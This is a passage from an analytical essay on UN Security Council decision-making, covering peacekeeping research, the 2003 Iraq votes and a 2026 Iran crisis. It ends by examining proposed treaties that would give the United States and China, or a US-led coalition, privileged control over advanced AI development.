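| Interests | Weak, except for France | France, Britain and Arab states wanted action; Gaddafi had no protector | Russia protected an ally |
| Cost | Probably decisive | Kept low by relying on air power | Helped deter Western governments from acting alone |
| Distrust | Limited, mainly of France | Not enough to prevent the vote | Real for South Africa and others; secondary for Russia |

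### What larger samples show

Three cases are too few to show whether the Council usually acts according to need or its permanent members' interests. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing many conflicts.

Michael Gilligan and Stephen Stedman, in *Where Do the Peacekeepers Go?* (2003), found that a civil war was more likely to get a UN mission if it had killed more people, and less likely if the government had a large army. Wars in Asia were the least likely to get one. The effect of army size does not depend on the veto. A government that can fight off peacekeepers, or make their work difficult, gets some of the protection that the permanent members have by law.

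Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt studied international crises between 1945 and 2002 in *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (2012). They found that the danger of a crisis predicted UN involvement better than the five permanent members' stakes in it did. But they counted fairly mild responses as involvement, so the finding does not show that the UN acted firmly in the worst cases.

Martin Binder's *The United Nations and the Politics of Selective Humanitarian Intervention* examines how the UN responded to humanitarian crises after the Cold War, considering the scale of suffering, the spillover into neighbouring countries, the target's power to resist and what the UN had already committed. Because no single condition is enough to explain intervention, he looks for combinations of them. This seems a better description of how governments decide than a single cause would be. But in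 April 1994 Rwanda had mass killing, a weak army, refugees crossing the border and a UN force already in place, and the Council still shrank the force.

Lundgren and Klamberg looked at every year in which a country had a civil war between 1989 and 2019, 905 cases in all, and checked whether the Council held a formal meeting about the war that year. In their model, a conflict with 25 battle deaths in a year has about a 35% chance of a meeting, and an otherwise identical conflict with 25,000 deaths has a chance of around 60%. Deadlier wars are therefore more likely to get a meeting, but even very deadly ones often go a year without one.

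The link between battle deaths and the Council's attention became clear only after 2005, the year of the World Summit's promise on mass atrocities. But the numbers of refugees and of civilians deliberately killed, the harms that promise was about, did not clearly predict attention in the main results. They did when Lundgren and Klamberg used the previous year's figures, so the Council may react to these harms late.

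The five also use the agenda differently. Countries that matter more to American trade are less likely to come up on the agenda, while countries politically close to Russia are more likely to. Lundgren and Klamberg suggest this is because the United States can take important problems to NATO or handle them itself, while Russia has fewer alternatives. But they concede that other members may be raising conflicts near Russia to embarrass it.

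Their most surprising finding is that the Council is slightly more likely to discuss a conflict when the five disagree about it. This makes sense because putting a subject on the agenda is a procedural decision, which no permanent member can veto. A member could once get round this with the double veto, but under an informal agreement none of the five has used it since 1959. Any government with a strong enough interest can therefore usually get a debate, as the Western members did on Syria even though they expected Russia and China to veto any resolution that followed.

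These studies disagree less than they seem to, because they explain different outcomes, namely whether the Council meets, passes a resolution or sends troops. Deaths help to get a conflict discussed, but whether troops are sent depends more on how strong the country's government is and whether some state is willing to pay. On prevention, *Where, when, and how does the UN work to prevent civil war*, a study of disputes over self-determination, argues that the Council considers a dispute's history of violence and the danger to its region, but that its internal politics lead it to give less attention to the nature of the dispute itself.

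### Whether peacekeeping works

There is fairly strong evidence that the Council's missions do some good, so it matters where the Council sends them.

Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2013) studied African civil wars month by month from 1991 to 2008. Their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths a month in a typical conflict with no UN troops, and fewer than two with 8,000. Unarmed observers did not have this effect. In a second study, they estimated that increasing a mission from zero to 10,000 troops cut battle deaths by over 70%. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Virginia Page Fortna estimates that peacekeepers reduce the risk of another war after a ceasefire by more than half.

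The UN does not choose where to send peacekeepers at random, which makes their effect hard to measure. Suppose it sends troops to Liberia, where a ceasefire is shaky, and not to a country where both sides are exhausted and ready to stop fighting. If war returns in Liberia, the mission looks useless, even though war might have returned sooner without it. Selection can also make peacekeeping look more effective than it is, because peacekeepers usually need the government's consent, and a government that consents may already want peace.

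Fortna found that the UN tends to go to the harder cases, so a simple comparison understates what peacekeepers achieve. Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008) compared conflicts with missions to similar conflicts without them. Missions sent after a war had ended made peace last longer, but missions sent into an ongoing war did not shorten it. This method can account only for measured differences between conflicts, and nobody has a good measure of how much a warlord wants to stop fighting.

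Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek (2020) found a cleverer solution, using the timing of elected terms much as the aid studies did. If African members' terms change how many peacekeepers go to a country, researchers can compare periods of higher and lower deployment almost as if deployment had been set at random. Carnegie and Mikulaschek found that African members with more power at a given time sent more peacekeepers to the places they cared about, and that the additional troops protected civilians. The method assumes that a member affects the war only through the troops. If the member also sends mediators or money, the estimated effect of peacekeepers will include the effect of that help.

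Håvard Hegre, Lisa Hultman and Håvard Nygård (2019) used earlier data to simulate the effects of more peacekeeping. They estimate that if the UN had spent $200 billion on missions with strong mandates between 2001 and 2013, it could have cut major armed conflict by up to two-thirds and saved 150,000 lives, compared with no missions at all. That is about $15 billion a year, nearly twice the UN's highest actual peacekeeping budget. The simulation assumes that the additional missions would have worked as well as the real ones, which is optimistic if the UN had already sent missions to the places that were easiest to help.

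All of this evidence comes from countries where no permanent member was determined to keep the UN out. It shows that peacekeepers helped in other countries' wars, such as those in Liberia and Sierra Leone, but we can't use it to predict what they would do in Ukraine, because the Council could not send them there without Russia's agreement.

### When a permanent member is at war

The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member or authorized force against one, mainly because of the veto. In 1956 the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Hungary, and in 1980 it vetoed one on its invasion of Afghanistan. The United States vetoed a draft on its invasion of Grenada in 1983.

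Governments can also keep the Council from debating a crisis at all. In August 1969 Ireland asked the Council to discuss the violence in Northern Ireland. Members let the Irish foreign minister speak and then adjourned without adopting the agenda. The Council never formally took up Russia's wars in Chechnya, which killed tens of thousands of people. Chesterman includes Vietnam among the major wars that permanent members kept off the agenda or on which they blocked action by using or threatening a veto. The United States did get Vietnam onto the agenda in February 1966, but the Council never went on to debate it.

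This protection comes with a permanent seat, not simply with power. When Chinese troops fought UN forces in Korea, Taipei still held China's seat. The Soviet Union vetoed a Council draft on Beijing's behalf in November 1950, but Beijing had no vote in the General Assembly, which found it guilty of aggression and recommended an arms embargo. The Assembly has not recommended an embargo against any permanent member since.

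The exemption can extend to soldiers as well. The February 2011 resolution on Libya referred the country to the International Criminal Court, but it exempted people from any other state that had not joined the Court if they served in an operation the Council authorized. The United States had not joined, so the Council gave the Court jurisdiction over Libyans but not over Americans serving in the same war.

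### Iran, 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They said they wanted to destroy Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Iran claimed self-defence and struck Israel and several Gulf states that host American bases. Iran's ambassador said more than 1,300 people had died in Iran by 6 March. The Council met on the first day of the war, and the next day the United States took over its presidency for March.

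Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes two drafts that came to a vote on 11 March. Bahrain's draft, submitted on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan, condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours and demanded that they stop. It did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. Russia's draft named no country and urged all parties to stop fighting. China and Russia let Bahrain's draft pass by abstaining. Russia's draft failed, with only four of the nine votes it needed.

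| Draft, 2026 | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemns Iran's attacks on its neighbours, 11 March | 13 | 0 | 2 | Passes as resolution 2817 |
| Urges all parties to stop fighting, 11 March | 4 | 2 | 9 | Fails for lack of votes |
| Encourages states to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, 7 April | 11 | 2 | 2 | China and Russia veto it |

As with the Palestine draft of 2014, the American vote against the Russian draft did not count as a veto, because nine members abstained and the draft would have failed anyway. The text blamed nobody, but some members had a good reason to abstain, since Iran had attacked countries that were not at war with it, and several members argued that the Council should concentrate on the draft those countries had written. The Council still condemned the response to an attack and left out the attack itself. The United States could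 have used its veto as a last resort, but did not need to in either vote.

The third draft began much like the Libya resolution. Arab governments asked for action, and Bahrain's first version invoked Chapter VII and allowed "all necessary means", this time to keep the Strait of Hormuz open. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) follows the text through six revisions. Britain asked for a clearer mandate and apparently for a time limit, and France wanted force confined to defence. Bahrain first changed the wording to "all defensive means necessary" and finally dropped the authorization. The last version only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships.

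China and Russia vetoed it anyway, saying that others could read it as permission to use force without clear limits and that it ignored the causes of the crisis. The first complaint is understandable after Libya and was a fair criticism of the broad early drafts, but it is weaker against the text they vetoed, which authorized nothing. They had also vetoed the Syria draft of February 2012 after the dangerous wording was removed. The second complaint probably mattered more, because they did not want to help the United States deal with the consequences of a war they thought it had started.

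A ceasefire began on the day of that veto, but the United States and Iran had arranged it themselves. The Council's dispute over Iran has also damaged its ordinary work. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), disagreement over the restored sanctions kept members from agreeing on the year's chairs for the Council's subsidiary bodies. In March, China and Russia also held up the Council's monthly programme and lost a procedural vote, 11 to 2, on whether to discuss the sanctions.

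Bahrain and the United States then proposed another draft, on mines and illegal tolls in the strait, where shipping had fallen by over 90%, according to the United Nations (2026). In September, the UN's nuclear watchdog referred Iran to the Council for the first time in twenty years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*).

Iran has asked the Council to act against the United States too. After a debate on maritime security, Iran's mission said the Council must demand that Washington end its aggression and lift its naval blockade, according to Republic World's *Iran Blames US for Navigation Disruptions in Persian Gulf*. The Council would need nine votes and the consent of the United States to enforce such a demand.

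## Iraq, 2003: why states seek approval from a Council they call unfair

The United States did not need the Security Council's help to invade Iraq. It had the troops, and its veto protected it from any punishment the Council might order. It still spent six months seeking the Council's approval, invaded without it in March 2003, and asked for another resolution two months later. Most governments think the Council's procedures are unfair, which makes it puzzling that its approval was worth this much effort.

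### Four supporters and six undecided members

President George W. Bush took his case against Iraq to the General Assembly in September 2002. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, with even Syria voting in favour. The resolution declared Iraq in "material breach" of the disarmament terms that had ended the 1991 Gulf War, offered it a "final opportunity" to comply, and warned of "serious consequences".

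All fifteen members could vote for this because the text left open who would decide that Iraq had failed to comply. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured them that it contained no "hidden triggers" for war, but added that it did not stop any state from defending itself. France, Russia and China took it to mean that the Council would have to decide again.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq that month and found no stockpiles of banned weapons. On 24 February 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, which would have declared that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, wanted it most, because many members of Parliament from his own party opposed the war.

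The sponsors could count on four votes, their own and Bulgaria's. France, Russia, China, Germany and Syria were against. That left Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan, and the sponsors needed five of those six to reach the required nine votes. Any two of the six could therefore defeat the draft without a veto.

Both sides courted the undecided members. The French foreign minister and a British minister each toured the three African capitals. The Observer published a leaked memo in which an American intelligence agency asked for British help spying on several of the undecided delegations. Elected members usually gain aid when their votes matter, but this time the sponsors could not get the five more votes they needed. Chile suggested giving Iraq a few more weeks, and the United States refused.

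On 10 March President Jacques Chirac said that France would vote no whatever the circumstances. The sponsors withdrew the draft a week later and blamed him. This suited them, because the threatened veto made the failure look like one country's obstruction, although they had never found nine votes. Losing a vote would also have damaged their legal argument that they already had permission.

In 1990 the Council authorized force against Iraq in resolution 678. The legal case for the 2003 invasion was that the 1991 ceasefire had suspended that authority and Iraq's breach of the ceasefire terms revived it. The British attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, privately told Blair on 7 March that a second resolution would be the safest legal course. Ten days later he told Parliament that the existing resolutions were enough. The revival argument is weak because it lets individual members decide when to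 revive a permission that the Council gave collectively, and for a different war. *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq* warns that unlawful behaviour by the permanent members could undermine the Council's authority.

The invasion began on 20 March. On 22 May the Council adopted resolution 1483 by 14 votes to none, with Syria absent. France, Germany and Russia all voted for it. The resolution recognized the United States and Britain as occupying powers, ended the trade sanctions on Iraq and put the country's oil income into a new development fund, but it did not call the invasion lawful.

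### Limits that governments can defend together

Voeten (2005) argues in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize* that, since at least the Gulf War of 1991, states have behaved as if failing to get the Council's approval would harm them. In his account, the Council works as a pact among governments, which use its decisions to agree on which uses of force, especially American ones, they should resist. He does not think states are looking for a moral or legal verdict.

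Governments deciding whether to resist an American war face a coordination problem, which a Council vote can help to solve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Germany is thinking of withholding help. If enough other governments do the same, the United States suffers consequences, and Germany gains 2 from having defended a limit. If Germany does it alone, it only annoys a powerful ally and loses 3. If it goes along with the war, it neither gains nor loses. Germany should therefore refuse only if it thinks the chance that enough others will join is above 60%, since 0.6 × 2 equals 0.4 × 3. A public failure to win the Council's approval can raise that estimate above the threshold for many governments at once. They don't need to think the Council is fair, as long as they expect the others to take notice of it.

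The lack of Council approval did make it harder for the United States to get help in 2003. On 1 March Turkey's parliament narrowly failed to approve the passage of American troops, which ruled out an invasion from the north. In July India declined to send a division to help with the occupation, saying it could consider the request if there were an explicit UN mandate. But nothing these governments did was enough to stop the war. The resistance was also too brief to look like a firm defence of a limit, since France, Germany and Russia quickly voted for resolution 1483.

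### A symbol worth fighting over

Ian Hurd, who thinks the debate of 1945 helped make the Council legitimate, gives more weight to states' belief in that legitimacy. The Council has almost no means of its own to carry out its decisions, so its power depends on how highly governments regard it. In *Legitimacy, Power, and the Symbolic Life of the UN Security Council* (2002), he argues that this regard leads states to compete for a seat, a place on the Council's agenda or a peacekeeping mission as symbolic rewards.

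Weak states can use the symbols too. In the 1990s Libya was under Council sanctions for refusing to hand over two suspects in the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. It argued that its citizens could not get a fair trial in Britain or the United States. In 1998 African leaders announced that they would stop observing the sanctions unless the two governments accepted a trial in a neutral country. Britain and the United States agreed to hold it in the Netherlands.

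Hurd's account fits the legal argument over Iraq well. The United States claimed to be enforcing the Council's own resolutions, and its opponents cited the same resolutions against it. It could have denied the Council's right to judge, and a government that saw no value in the Council's name probably would have. But American officials could invoke the Council without believing in its authority. They may have cared only about what Turkish or British voters believed. In that case, Hurd's account needs evidence that those voters respected the Council and were not just looking for a reason to oppose an unpopular war.

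### What approval tells leaders and publics

Alexander Thompson (2006) would explain the same behaviour without assuming that states revere the Council. In *Coercion Through IOs*, he borrows from research on committees in the US Congress. When a committee of like-minded members endorses a bill, other legislators learn little, because the committee would have endorsed almost any similar bill. They learn more from the endorsement of a committee whose members hold varied views and whose median view is close to that of the whole chamber. He thinks the Security Council is the international body that most resembles this second kind of committee.

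Suppose a Turkish voter thinks there is a 50% chance that a planned war serves more than American interests. If the Council would approve 80% of such wars and 20% of wars that serve only American interests, its approval should raise the voter's estimate to 80%, and its refusal should lower it to 20%. If a coalition of America's friends would approve 95% of the first kind and 90% of the second, its approval should raise the estimate only from 50% to 51%.

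In Thompson's theory, foreign leaders can judge the likely effects of a war for themselves, but they do not know what the attacker ultimately wants. Going through the Council takes time, limits the attacker's freedom of action, and invites scrutiny afterwards. A government with large hidden ambitions would be unwilling to accept these constraints, so accepting them is a sign of limited aims.

Thompson's case study is the war of 1990–91. The elder President Bush obtained twelve resolutions before using force, and later wrote that marching on Baghdad would have gone beyond what they allowed. President François Mitterrand thought self-defence was a sufficient legal ground, but wanted a resolution anyway. He told the American secretary of state that "fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers." Nearly forty countries sent personnel, and Thompson lists about $54 billion in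 payments to the United States. About $37 billion of that came from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which would surely have paid for Iraq's defeat with or without the UN. The $17 billion from Germany, Japan and South Korea is better evidence that UN approval helped to win support.

Iraq in 2003 fits the part of the theory about publics. A Turkish diplomat told Thompson that a resolution "gives us something to work with domestically", and that his government did not have one for the second Iraq war. The case fits less well with the other part, that a state shows restraint by asking the Council first, because the United States kept saying it would act with or without the Council.

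How much people can learn from a Council refusal also depends on whether it comes from a veto or a lack of votes. A single veto may reflect only the interests of the state that cast it. Saddam Hussein's government, for instance, owed Russia large debts. A voter in Ankara can learn much more from a resolution's failure to win nine of the fifteen votes. The sponsors therefore had good reason to talk about Chirac's threatened veto rather than their failure to win over elected members such as Chile.

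| | Voeten | Hurd | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| What approval provides | A shared line between wars that governments will tolerate and wars they will resist | A respected name to attach to a war | Reassurance for leaders about aims, and for publics about consequences |
| What should follow without it | Other governments make the war costlier | The attacker claims the Council's name anyway, and others dispute it | Leaders suspect wider aims, and publics oppose helping |
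| Evidence from 2003 that fits | Refusals by Turkey and India | Both sides argued from resolution 1441 | Opinion polls; the Turkish diplomat's remark |
| Evidence that fits badly | The costs did not deter the war and soon faded | Officials may have used a symbol they did not believe in | The United States had said it would attack regardless |

### Opinion polls and experiments

Polls from January 2003 show how much the Council's approval mattered to foreign publics. EOS Gallup Europe found that 19% of Europeans supported the war. It asked people in thirty countries whether the United States should intervene without UN approval, and Slovakia was the only one where more people said yes than no. But in fifteen of the countries, more people said yes than no to their own country taking part if the Council approved. In a separate Gallup International poll, the prospect of UN authorization raised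 support by 46% in Canada and 29% in India.

Thompson contrasts the 19% with the roughly 70% of Western Europeans who supported intervention in the first Gulf War. The 70% cannot be a response to the Council's authorization of force, because the poll dates from October 1990, a month before that vote. The Council had already condemned Iraq and imposed sanctions, which may have raised support, but Iraq's recent conquest of a neighbour may have done so too. The answers within the 2003 polls are better evidence, because they concern the same war with and without approval, though people do not always react to a real vote as they tell a pollster they would.

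The Council's approval seems to matter to Americans as well. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter 2004) examines how the president's approval rating changed during every militarized dispute between the United States and another state from 1945 to 2001. Presidents usually gain support when a confrontation begins. They gained up to 9 points more when the Council backed them, after controlling for other influences.

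The two Iraq wars roughly match this. In Gallup's polls, the elder Bush gained 18 points when the war began in January 1991, and his son gained 13 in March 2003 without the Council's approval. But neither this comparison nor the regression can fully separate the effect of the Council's approval from the reasons for it, because the Council is more likely to back a war that already looks justified, and Americans are more likely to support such a war anyway.

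Survey experiments avoid this problem. The researcher describes an imaginary crisis to everyone, tells a randomly chosen group that the Council has approved military action, and compares the answers. Both groups judge the same crisis, so the quality of the war cannot explain a difference between them. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz also found in such experiments that the Council's endorsement makes Americans more willing to support force. The method shows that hearing about the Council's approval changes minds, but it cannot easily show how much that approval matters once a real war has been on television for weeks.

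Most of this research is about ordinary citizens, so Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020), in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force*, ran an experiment on people who make or debate foreign policy. The results for the American public also fit a simpler explanation than any of the three theories, namely that presidents go to the UN to become more popular at home. Thompson rejects this explanation for 1990, since the elder Bush was ready to fight without a majority in Congress or the polls, but it is harder to reject for Blair.

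### Complaints from the Assembly floor

None of this shows whether governments think the Council has a right to decide. Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, tried to find out from what governments say in the General Assembly's annual debate on a report of the Council's work. They took seven debates, one every three years from 1991 to 2009, and recorded the subject of each evaluative remark and whether it was positive or negative. If a speaker repeated a complaint in the same debate, they counted it once. This gave 1,531 statements by representatives of 117 states.

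The percentages in the last column come from their counts.

| Subject of the statement | Positive | Negative | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping within its legal powers | 25 | 124 | 17% |
| Procedure, in total | 252 | 731 | 26% |
| – transparency | 159 | 229 | 41% |
| – accountability | 73 | 175 | 29% |
| – participation | 14 | 212 | 6% |
| – dominance by the great powers | 6 | 115 | 5% |
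| Performance | 131 | 268 | 33% |
| All statements | 408 | 1,123 | 27% |

About two-thirds of the complaints are about procedure, so governments object to the Council more for unfair process than for poor results. They give it some credit for becoming more open, which requires the permanent five to give up little. They give it almost none on participation and great-power dominance, where improvement would mean sharing the privilege.

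Binder and Heupel see a problem for both Hurd and Thompson. Hurd claims that the Council's approval makes actions legitimate, but it is hard to see why it would if governments think so poorly of the Council. Thompson's argument suggests that the Council has no legitimacy, which doesn't explain why over a quarter of the remarks are favourable. Voeten's pact might lead one to expect governments to praise the Council for restraining a great power's use of force. Binder and Heupel looked for such praise and found none, and only three statements criticized the Council for failing to restrain one.

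Those results may be less damaging to Voeten's and Hurd's arguments than they appear. A government can rely on the Council as an alarm without praising it in speeches. A delegate who demands a fairer procedure is usually asking for a larger share in the Council's decisions, which makes sense only if those decisions matter. Nicaragua, for example, wanted to make the Council answerable to the Assembly, not to abolish it. A citizen can despise a parliament and still think its laws are binding, and speeches about the Council are likewise a better measure of satisfaction with it than of belief in its right to decide.

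The share of positive remarks rose from 22% in 1991 to 36% in October 2003, the highest of the seven debates, and then fell to 19% in 2006. The 2003 debate took place seven months after the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's approval. Different states speak each year, so the peak may be due to chance. Refusing to approve the invasion may also have raised the Council's reputation, particularly as the alleged weapons had not been found. *Screening power* (Thompson, 2009) describes how commentators lamented the Council's failure over Iraq. However, many governments would have thought worse of the Council if it had approved the invasion.

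Surveys of public trust in the UN do not help much on this point because they normally cover the whole organization, and a respondent in Kenya may be thinking of food aid.

### Why the Americans came back

The United States returned to the Council in May 2003 because it needed a resolution to finance the occupation, whatever it thought of the Council itself. The sanctions of 1990 still forbade states to buy Iraqi oil outside a UN programme, and only the Council could lift them. France or Russia could have vetoed a resolution lifting them. Companies and banks would also have been nervous about oil that an occupying army was selling without clear legal title.

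Self-interest also explains why France, Germany and Russia voted for resolution 1483. They could not undo the invasion, but by supporting the resolution they repaired relations with Washington, got a UN envoy into Baghdad, and kept the Council involved in a question that the Americans might otherwise have settled alone.

The United States next wanted troops from other countries, but Council approval did not automatically make governments willing to help. In October 2003 the Council unanimously authorized a multinational force in Iraq, in resolution 1511. France, Germany and Russia voted for the resolution but said they would send no troops, and Pakistan and India stayed out too. Because the approval came after the invasion, it could not persuade anyone that the United States had accepted limits beforehand, and by then the occupation was visibly dangerous.

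Belief in the Council's right to decide is easiest to see in states that risked something for it. Canada, which trades more with the United States than with anyone else, refused to join the invasion without a new resolution. Chile withheld its support while it was waiting for an American trade agreement. Their motives were mixed, because voters in both countries opposed the war and the missing resolution gave their governments a polite reason to refuse. But they could use that reason only because other people accepted the lack of a resolution as good grounds for refusing.

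Governments may also have turned to the Council because they had no good alternative. NATO, which had served as a substitute in Kosovo in 1999, was split over Iraq, and the United States would not have won a vote in the General Assembly.

Habit is probably the least reliable reason for states to seek Council approval. Thompson wrote in 2006 that intervening without some effort to gain approval had become "virtually obsolete". The United States later bombed Syrian government targets in 2017 and 2018 and Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without asking the Council, and it went to war with Iran in 2026 without a mandate. These were all air campaigns that needed few partners. But when the Trump administration wanted other countries to send soldiers to Gaza in November 2025, it went to the Council. Several governments it hoped to recruit, mostly in Muslim countries, had said they would want a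 UN mandate first. The Council authorized the force in resolution 2803 by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

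## Proposals to give frontier AI states a privileged position

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published a draft treaty centred on a council much smaller than the Security Council. They want governments to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Two months later, the research organization Forethought proposed in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that a coalition led by the United States should build very advanced AI before anyone else does.

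Both plans would give a few governments rights that other members could not obtain under the ordinary rules. Neither has been implemented, and no international body today gives any state a veto over AI.

### A council of two

Under the draft treaty, every party, including the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some models of 2025 already exceeded. Smaller runs would need approval only if they used more than 10²² operations. Any cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to be in a monitored facility.

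An Executive Council governs the treaty, and its first members are the United States and China. It sets policy, adopts the budget and approves surprise inspections. It also appoints and can dismiss the Director-General of a technical body that runs the system day to day. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto any decision of the technical body. The Director-General can change the training limits at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

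A university in Brazil that wanted to train a translation model with 5 × 10²² operations would have to give the technical body access to all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would then each have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or ask for changes, and the article on training does not limit their reasons. An American company with the same plan would also need the Chinese inspector's approval, so the rule constrains the two leading states too, but Brazil has no right to refuse or change anyone else's training runs.

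States are treated less equally when one suspects another of cheating. Any party may request a surprise inspection, but the Council must approve it by consensus. If Brazil suspects that there is a hidden data centre in Nevada, the United States can block the inspection, and China can do the same for one in Sichuan. Scher and colleagues took the idea of surprise inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the accused state cannot vote.

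In practice the two governments would rely heavily on their own spies. The draft is written on that assumption and requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing, a right it gives to no other party.

The consensus rule apparently also applies when the Council decides whether a party has broken the treaty, so the Council could not find the United States or China in violation without that country's agreement. If it does find a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the party give up hardware or call for sanctions.

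Article XII of the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state or group that it has credible evidence is building superintelligence. These include sabotage by hacking and, as a last resort, military strikes, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each action afterwards, so the United States would have a veto in the review of an American strike. The draft justifies Protective Actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. This argument is weak, because Article 51 covers self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run is not one. If the argument fails, the Charter's ban on force overrides the treaty.

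### Joining the Council and leaving the treaty

Scher and colleagues expect the Executive Council to grow, perhaps to include states with significant power or leverage over AI. They set no criteria for adding members and leave the seats to negotiation. Changes to the governance structure require an amendment, so a new member would apparently need the consent of only the United States and China.

Those two would have a good reason to refuse. Every member of the Executive Council has a veto, so all members have equal power on the Shapley–Shubik index. A third member would cut the share of each of the first two from 50% to 33%, and a fourth would cut it to 25%. The UN's permanent five could add non-veto seats while losing little power, but the draft has no such seats. The Council can instead invite chosen parties to take part in its debates and show them sensitive information.

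The two Council members also control changes to the text. The Council sends a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the two members agree on it. Other parties attend a review conference every three years and may recommend changes, which the Council does not have to accept. According to the commentary on the draft, amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but the article itself requires only the agreement of the two Council members.

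Under the draft treaty, two governments could rewrite the obligations of all the rest, which is a much greater privilege than the permanent five have. Each of the five can block an amendment to the UN Charter, but together they cannot pass one without the votes of 124 other states.

A party that dislikes the new terms may withdraw on twelve months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards it remains open to attack if it appears to be building superintelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea, which have large chip industries, could leave only by giving up much of what makes them important to AI.

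In return, a party keeps lawful access to AI chips, which countries outside the treaty lose. It can train small models freely, raise disputes and ask for inspections. It pays nothing towards the regular budget, which the Council's members fund. Scher and colleagues also mention security and access to computing infrastructure as inducements. The largest benefit would be protection from superintelligence, so the bargain's value to a country like Brazil depends mostly on how real that danger is.

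### A majority shareholder

Forethought proposes a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, an international satellite organization founded in 1964, in which members' votes depended on how much they invested. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips.

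| Holder | Share of equity | Does it carry votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |

A country is in good standing if it does not train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission and does not attack the project's members. In return, it receives cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refuse these terms lose all AI-related trade.

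Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, can pass or block any of them alone. On the Shapley–Shubik index, it has 100% of the power over these decisions, compared with 19.63% for each permanent member of the Security Council.

Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, what goals the AI may have, when to deploy it, which countries are in good standing, and how to amend the treaty. If all the equity carries votes, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach that threshold. The eight other founders hold 15 points between them, so a proposal that they and the United States all support passes with 67%. If their stakes are equal and one of them refuses, the proposal fails with 65.1%.

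The other founders are weaker than that suggests, because the United States can find the votes elsewhere. If India and some of the Gulf states bought the whole 23% and voted with Washington, an American proposal would have 75% and pass even if all eight other founders opposed it. To block an American proposal, its opponents need more than a third of the total vote, which is about 70% of the votes the United States does not hold.

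In Forethought's summary, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine), so any four founders could block one. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this safeguard and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

The omission matters because the plan does not say whether shares without votes count towards the total. Companies may buy some of the 23%, but their shares carry no votes. Non-member countries in good standing get equity, but the draft lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. If shares without votes do not count, the American share of the vote rises.

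| Shares that count as votes | Total | United States' share | Further points it needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except those of countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All except the 23% for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only those of the nine founders | 67 | 77.6% | None |

The last two rows apply on the project's first day as well as in a future where companies have bought everything on offer, because the plan sells the 23% in stages. Until enough countries had bought shares, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. This is probably an oversight, since Forethought presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. Restoring the founders' test would fix it, as would counting unsold and non-voting shares in the total, which would keep the United States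 at 52%.

Most other countries would have little say under any version. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would get a seat on the board. Half of the 10% for countries in good standing would be divided equally among them and half by population. If every UN member qualified, India, the world's most populous country, would receive about 0.9% without investing, so it would have to invest to get a seat.

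The founders would have some protection that does not depend on votes. Half of the project's computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock it. Forethought says these measures guard against the United States taking over the project. They could stop a takeover, but they would not give Canada or Japan a say in what the AI should be for.

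The arrangement is also temporary, and permanent terms would have to replace it within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat also moved from interim to permanent terms. An American company began with 61% of it, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped any one member's vote at 40%. This precedent is encouraging, although the United States gave up far less by sharing control of telephone satellites than it would by sharing control of AGI.

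### The argument from control of the technology

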